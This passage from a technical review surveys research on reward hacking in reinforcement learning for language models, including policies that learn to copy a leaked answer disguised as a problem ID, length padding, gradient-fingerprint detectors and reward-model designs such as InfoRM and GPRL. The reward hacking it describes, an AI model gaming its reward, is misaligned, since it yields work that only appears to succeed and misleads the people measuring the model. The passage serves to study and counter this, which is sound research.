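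An exploit that works on every prompt could well be a flat peak. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such an exploit in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID, so copying the ID earned the full reward on every problem. They measured the true reward on prompts without the leaked answer.

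Gradient regularisation and SAM only delayed the hacking. After one pass through the training data, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.44 with SAM. After two passes, it was zero for all three. This matches the shortcut example, where the exact penalty slows a rare shortcut but doesn't stop it. A stronger penalty might have delayed the hacking for longer. Deng and colleagues don't report how sharp the final policies were, so the test shows that the remedy can fail, but not that the policy had reached a flat peak.

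### How many directions does the policy itself move in?

A different approach is to look at how the policy's weights have changed, instead of at the landscape around them. For each weight matrix, one subtracts the original weights W₀ from the current ones and takes the singular value decomposition of the difference:

W − W₀ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

The term with the largest singular value, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, is the rank-one part of the update. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only this part, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, did not show this pattern.

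A "rank-one" change is less simple than it sounds, because each matrix has its own leading direction, and a model with 28 layers and seven matrices in each has 196 of them. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that the rank-one part makes up only a small share of the update's total size and would have little effect without scaling. The leading direction of the update also isn't a leading direction of the original weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing those principal weights, which the paper uses as a proxy for directions of high curvature, whereas supervised fine-tuning targets them.

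Ye and colleagues came close to testing whether the rank-one part contains the real learning and the rest contains the hacking. Every ten training steps, they discarded everything except the rank-one part. The training reward was much lower than with ordinary training, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. They conclude that the other directions mostly fit the policy to its training problems, which is overfitting rather than exploiting a flaw in the reward.

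The other, smaller directions were also useful, since removing them lowered performance on general knowledge, following instructions and safety in most of the models tested. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4 to 73.2. So we can't treat these directions as a sign of hacking, and a developer couldn't detect hacking by counting them.

### Does the policy change direction when it starts to hack?

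Deng and colleagues used the same decomposition to compare a clean run with one that learned to copy the leaked answer. They measured the cosine between the leading output direction u₁ at step 20 and at step 80. Averaged across layers, it was about 0.8 in the clean run (an angle of roughly 37 degrees) and about 0.6 in the hacking run (roughly 53 degrees). In the layers where the direction changed most, the hacking run's cosine was sometimes below 0.1. Using the five leading directions instead of one gave a similar gap between the runs.

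This comparison describes hacking but doesn't show that one could predict it. Ordinary training nearly reached its maximum score within about 50 steps, so the measurement at step 80 came after the policy had learned to copy. One would have to compare checkpoints only a few steps apart to find out whether the direction turns before the true reward falls.

Even then, a change of direction would be an ambiguous sign of hacking. A policy might change direction for a legitimate reason, such as moving from easy problems to hard ones. And a policy that hacks from the first step might never change direction, because copying would already be its leading direction at step 20.

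Deng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the right direction in advance. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the leading directions of that update. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. The policy did not start hacking within 400 steps when they used one trusted direction per matrix, but it started after about 200 when they used five or ten. After two passes through the data, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53.

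Two passes come to about 190 steps at the batch size they used, so for five and ten directions the comparison ends just before hacking begins. The remedy also needs clean examples, which a developer may not have if the loophole is unknown. A useful control would be to keep the same number of directions but choose them at random. If that delayed hacking as much, the benefit would come from restricting the policy, not from choosing trustworthy directions.

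Cai and colleagues found that the rank-one part of these updates changes almost linearly during training, and they used early checkpoints to predict the final weights. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolates in a similar way, although it cites other work that disputes the linearity. A developer could extrapolate a policy a few hundred steps ahead and test the result for hacking before training gets there, which might reveal an exploit that is already growing. But if hacking changes the direction of the updates, extrapolating from checkpoints before that change would miss it.

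### Fingerprints of single responses

The strongest evidence for an early warning comes from the gradients of individual responses. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction in which the weights would move to make that response more likely. The method has four steps:

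1. Choose the five layers that change the hidden states most, and add a small set of trainable weights to each.
2. Compute the gradient for each response in these added weights only.
3. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length one. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters, and inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each to decide which cluster is hacking. In the experiments, language models did this inspection.

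They tested the method on mathematics problems with the same kind of leaked answer, on programming tasks with a similar leak, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a policy can get right by guessing. To identify hacking in mathematics and programming, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. They counted a response as hacked if it was correct with the original leak and wrong with the false one.

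They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hacked responses a method finds with the share of the responses it flags that are actually hacked. On programming, the fingerprints scored about 80%. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the answer is fixed scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. On mathematics, the fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, well before it dominated at around step 20. In those early steps, the other two methods scored at most 53% and 43%.

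The method stopped working well once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. It is therefore useful as an early warning but not as a test of a finished policy. It also relies on someone recognising hacking in the sample of 16. If neither cluster looks hacked to that person, the method can't identify which one is, even though the fingerprints separate them.

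The direction of the gradient clearly separated hacked responses from honest ones, but its length did not. This doesn't contradict Ackermann and colleagues, who measured the gradient of the average score over many responses instead. It suggests that a monitor should record more than the gradient's length.

Wang and colleagues also used the fingerprints to reduce hacking. They stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled correct responses, discarded those that looked hacked and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table shows accuracy as measured by the false-hint test.

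| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Continued reinforcement learning with the leak | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Policy before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On mathematics, most of the advantage over continued training came from stopping early, which alone preserved 30.5%. Choosing responses by fingerprint added 6.6 points, compared with 1.5 for choosing at random. On programming, choosing at random made the policy worse than before fine-tuning, and only choosing by fingerprint improved it.

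## Is a reward model safer with fewer sensitive directions or with more?

Researchers have also tried to prevent reward hacking by redesigning the reward model, but in opposite ways. One method passes each response through a narrow layer, so that less information about the response can affect the score. Another replaces the single score with several. Both reportedly reduce reward hacking, which is puzzling if a reward model's safety depends on how many directions it is sensitive to.

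### Less information for the score

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues replace the reward head with two parts and call the result InfoRM. The encoder, a linear layer, turns the last hidden state into a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each of 128 or 256 latent coordinates. During training, the model draws a random value for each coordinate from that distribution. The decoder, a small non-linear network, turns the values into a score. For each pair, training minimises

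L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + β(K⁺ + K⁻), where K = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + sᵢ² − 1 − ln sᵢ²).

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the latent values and standard normal noise. A coordinate with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every response adds nothing to K and carries no information. A coordinate with μ = ±1 and s = 0.5 adds 0.82 to K per response, so with β = 0.1 it adds 0.16 to the loss for each pair. Training should keep it only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by more than that. This is a substantial amount compared with 0.69, the Bradley-Terry loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

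This bottleneck limits information, not the number of sensitive directions. An ordinary reward head is sensitive to one direction in the last hidden state, but InfoRM can be sensitive to more because its decoder is non-linear. The number may be lower than an ordinary reward model's in earlier layers, but Miao and colleagues don't measure it.

They also don't test how the latent size affects the results. Their sensitivity analysis varies β, and performance was best at β = 0.1. With weaker compression, signs of hacking increased sharply late in training, but they measured those signs in the latent space, which β shapes.

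### Hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses lie far from ordinary ones in this latent space. They measured the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((z − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m)),

where z is a response's latent vector, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance for responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. The distance counts each step in units of normal variation. A step of one unit adds 100 to D² along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 along one with a standard deviation of 2.

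GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses had much larger distances than the others. In an ordinary reward model's hidden states, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

Drift is easier to detect in a low-dimensional space. If latent vectors follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, D² averages 128, and only 1% of ordinary responses exceed 168. An otherwise average response would have to move about 6.3 standard deviations along one direction to cross that threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, it would have to move 14.6, because the other directions add more random variation. This advantage disappears if the compression discards the direction in which the policy drifts.

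Miao and colleagues subtract the distance penalty γD from the score during training. They also track the share of responses beyond the 1% threshold to measure how severe the hacking is.

### Compression or the distance penalty?

The table shows the two changes separately. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons the policy won minus the percentage it lost, as judged by GPT-4. The helpful prompts are ordinary requests, and the harmless prompts test how the policy responds to harmful requests.

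| Language model | InfoRM vs ordinary reward model (helpful / harmless) | InfoRM with penalty vs InfoRM (helpful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +45 / +56 | +4 / +23 |
| Mistral-7B | +67 / +59 | +12 / +22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +58 / +64 | +3 / +15 |
| Llama3-8B | +20 / +63 | +5 / +26 |

Compression seems to account for most of the improvement, but the ordinary reward model in this comparison had no Kullback-Leibler penalty. With that penalty, the ordinary model beat InfoRM on harmless prompts by 8 points with Qwen2.5 and 2 points with Llama3, and lost by only 5 to 7 points with the other two language models. Adding the distance penalty put InfoRM ahead with all four. On helpful prompts, InfoRM was far ahead even without the distance penalty. The distance penalty therefore mattered most on harmless prompts, where policies were most prone to hacking.

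The experiments don't include an ordinary reward model with the distance penalty, which Miao and colleagues consider applicable only in InfoRM's latent space. They could still take the score from an ordinary reward model and the distance from InfoRM. They did something similar by training a policy against an ordinary reward model and stopping once the share of outliers in InfoRM's space rose. Stopping early improved the policy substantially, and the policy outperformed one trained with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. So some of InfoRM's benefit comes from detecting drift and doesn't require a compressed score.

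The theoretical case for the penalty is weaker. Miao and colleagues argue that it is equivalent to training against the least favourable plausible reward model. Their proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, but both answer the same prompt. Subject matter varies widely between prompts and hardly at all within a pair, so the distance has the same weakness as AdvPO's uncertainty estimate. The proof also treats the worst case for the average response as equal to the average of the worst cases, but the analysis of AdvPO showed that the two can differ.

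### Errors that survive averaging

An older remedy is the ensemble, in which developers train several reward models and use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Miao and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking, although Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "do not eliminate" it. In the tests of InfoRM, ensembles came much closer to its performance than single reward models did. On helpful prompts with Qwen2.5, InfoRM led a single model by 58 points but an averaged ensemble by only 13.

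Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. If each model's error has a shared part with variance A and an individual part with variance B, the average of m models has an error variance of A + B/m. In the earlier linear example, best-of-N lost 38% of the attainable quality when the error variance was 1.6. If all of that variance is individual, averaging five models reduces the loss to 13%. If half the variance is shared, the loss is still 29% with five models, and adding more cannot reduce it below 25%.

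Reward models that learn from the same annotators can all pick up the same bias, such as a preference for length. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of these models or penalising disagreement between them doesn't help with a shared bias, because the models agree. Ensembles should work better against accidental flaws like those that Adv-RM found.

If the models are linear heads on the same hidden state, their average is also a linear head and is sensitive to only one direction in that state, so any improvement comes from that direction being a better one.

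Compression and averaging may complement each other. In the earlier conference version, *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), InfoRM beat an ordinary ensemble by 19 points on helpful prompts, and an ensemble of InfoRM models beat the same baseline by 33.

### Several axes instead of one score

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, blame reward hacking on the single score. They argue that training improves whichever quality the score is most sensitive to and neglects the rest. Their method, GPRL, uses a preference model that assigns each response a point in each of k planes. In one plane, response i beats response j by

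ρᵢρⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where ρ is a point's distance from the centre and θ its angle. Three responses at 0°, 120° and 240° each beat one of the others and lose to the other, which no single score can represent.

The policy then learns as follows:

1. It writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. In each plane, the method averages each response's margin over the other seven.
3. It rescales these averages separately in each plane, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
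4. It adds up the planes, with weights that depend on the prompt, and updates the policy with the total.

Suppose the margins have a standard deviation of 0.4 in a plane that reflects length and 0.05 in one that reflects accuracy. With equal weights and no rescaling, length would count eight times as much as accuracy. Rescaling makes them count equally, but it also magnifies meaningless differences in accuracy if all eight responses are about equally accurate.

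GPRL also tracks each plane's share of the margin variance and measures how much the shares have changed since the start of training, using Kullback-Leibler divergence. If three planes start with equal shares, the divergence passes the default threshold of 0.2 when one plane's share reaches about 65%. A controller then lowers the weight of planes whose share has grown, raises the weight of the others, and restricts how far the policy can move.

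### What the extra axes achieved

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge. Training with GPRL gave a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a similar training algorithm with an ordinary reward model. The GPRL responses were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens instead of 1,893. The table shows how the number of planes affected the result.

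| Planes (k) | Win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| 2 | 51.9% | 1,671 |
| 3 | 56.5% | 1,600 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 1,612 |
| 6 | 55.7% | 1,648 |

Adding planes helped up to three, a limit that Umer and colleagues attribute to their preference dataset, not to a general rule. Extra planes alone weren't enough. SPPO, an older training method, did worse with the multi-plane model than with an ordinary one (39.5% against 42.6%) and produced longer responses. Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered GPRL's win rate to 52.3% and lengthened its responses to 2,104 tokens.

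The theoretical argument for several axes is less convincing. Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL rejects a policy that exploits one axis if its weighted losses on the other axes exceed its weighted gain on that one. The same is true of any weighted sum, including a single score such as 3a + 5c. GPRL also reduces each response to one number, so a policy can still trade one quality for another.

The evidence for the controller is also unclear. Results were 3.7 points lower without it after three passes through the data and 8.7 points lower after five. But the divergence without it was only 0.11 after three passes, and the controller acts only above 0.2. Either the divergence was higher earlier in training or something else caused the difference. The monitor can also miss an exploit that has spread to every response. If all eight responses contain the same padding, the variance in the length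 plane falls, and the controller may give that plane more weight.

Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL can't recover a quality that the preference model doesn't represent, and that rescaling amplifies any biases the model has. They don't prove that the controller is stable, and poor settings could make it oscillate. They tuned and compared the method mainly on one policy, one preference dataset and one set of prompts.

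### Preferences that no single score can fit

Representing more features can reveal disagreements between annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses described by two yes-or-no features: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. This can happen when three equal groups of annotators rank the responses y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂.

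A reward model that uses only the first feature must give y₁ and y₃ equal scores, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that uses both features can score all three differently, but it still can't fit the preferences. A preference of two thirds requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around any cycle add up to zero.

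Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest possible value, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain visible but that no score can fit. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

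With either one feature or two, the best fit in the example gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses, so the example doesn't show that the richer model is worse. The excess is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two. Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the scoring function can ignore them. If the total loss rises when features are added, the cause must be the fitting procedure, such as limited data or incomplete optimisation, or a restriction on which scores are allowed.

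The paper is still relevant to reward hacking because it considers how errors change as the policy shifts towards high-scoring responses. The average embedding error rises if the error is larger on the pairs of responses that training favours. Improving the fit on the current responses doesn't prevent this.

### The cost of a flat score

A reward model could avoid many exploits by giving almost every response the same score, but it would also teach the policy very little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can happen even if the model ranks every response correctly. They measure the reward variance, which is the variance of the score over the policy's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

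(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 give a variance of 0.000025, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.16. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the lower bound on training time is about 19 times larger in the first.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They made one reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that differences in units couldn't explain the results. Training with the perfectly accurate model, which had a variance of 0.11, raised the true reward much more slowly than training with several less accurate models. Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the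 data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

Early in training, one inaccurate reward model worked better than ArmoRM. But with longer training against inaccurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Higher variance speeds up learning, including the learning of exploits. This problem doesn't arise for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

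Reward variance doesn't reveal the number of sensitive directions, because one strong direction and 100 weak ones can produce the same variance.

Ackermann and colleagues recommend a different kind of flatness. They want the policy to end at a maximum around which the expected score changes little, whereas Razin and colleagues warn against a score with too little slope for the policy to get there.

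### Penalising steep slopes

A developer could also add a penalty on the reward model's slopes during training. At the last hidden state, penalising the squared slope of a linear reward head is the same as ordinary weight decay on its weights w. With a penalty of (c/2)‖w‖², the trained weight along a direction shrinks by a factor of roughly

λ/(λ + c),

where λ is the curvature of the training loss along that direction.

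In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, λ was about 2,000 for accuracy and 1 for invented sources. With c = 10, the weight on accuracy shrinks by 0.5% and the weight on invented sources by 91%. The penalty therefore removes most of a stray weight that few comparisons support. But if the true weight on invented sources is −1, the reward model now barely penalises them. It nearly ignores a direction that the comparisons had left undetermined, and the policy can benefit from neglecting that direction.

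The penalty also does little to reduce biases that the data support. If thousands of pairs favor longer responses, λ is large in that direction and the length bias remains. A penalty at earlier layers would differ from weight decay on the head, but it would still have to distinguish steep slopes that reflect quality from those that don't.

### Number of directions or match with quality?

Better accuracy on unfamiliar responses could explain InfoRM's results, regardless of how many directions it is sensitive to. InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on the kinds of pairs it was trained on, but more accurate on unfamiliar ones. With Llama2-7B, its accuracy was 68.7% on RewardBench, versus 64.9% for the ordinary model, and 46.9% versus 40.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. A score that matches quality better on unfamiliar responses should be harder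 to exploit.

The same explanation could apply to GPRL, since a preference model with three planes may simply predict preferences better than one with a single plane. Isolating the effect of the number of planes would require comparing models that are equally accurate on the policy's own responses throughout training. HARVE's edits show that the match can improve while the number stays the same.

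The number of directions may still matter for detecting exploitation. In the earlier linear model, a distance penalty worked well with one undetermined direction but not with 4,000. InfoRM's small latent space may help its distance penalty for the same reason. Varying the latent size while holding the reward model's accuracy fixed would test this.
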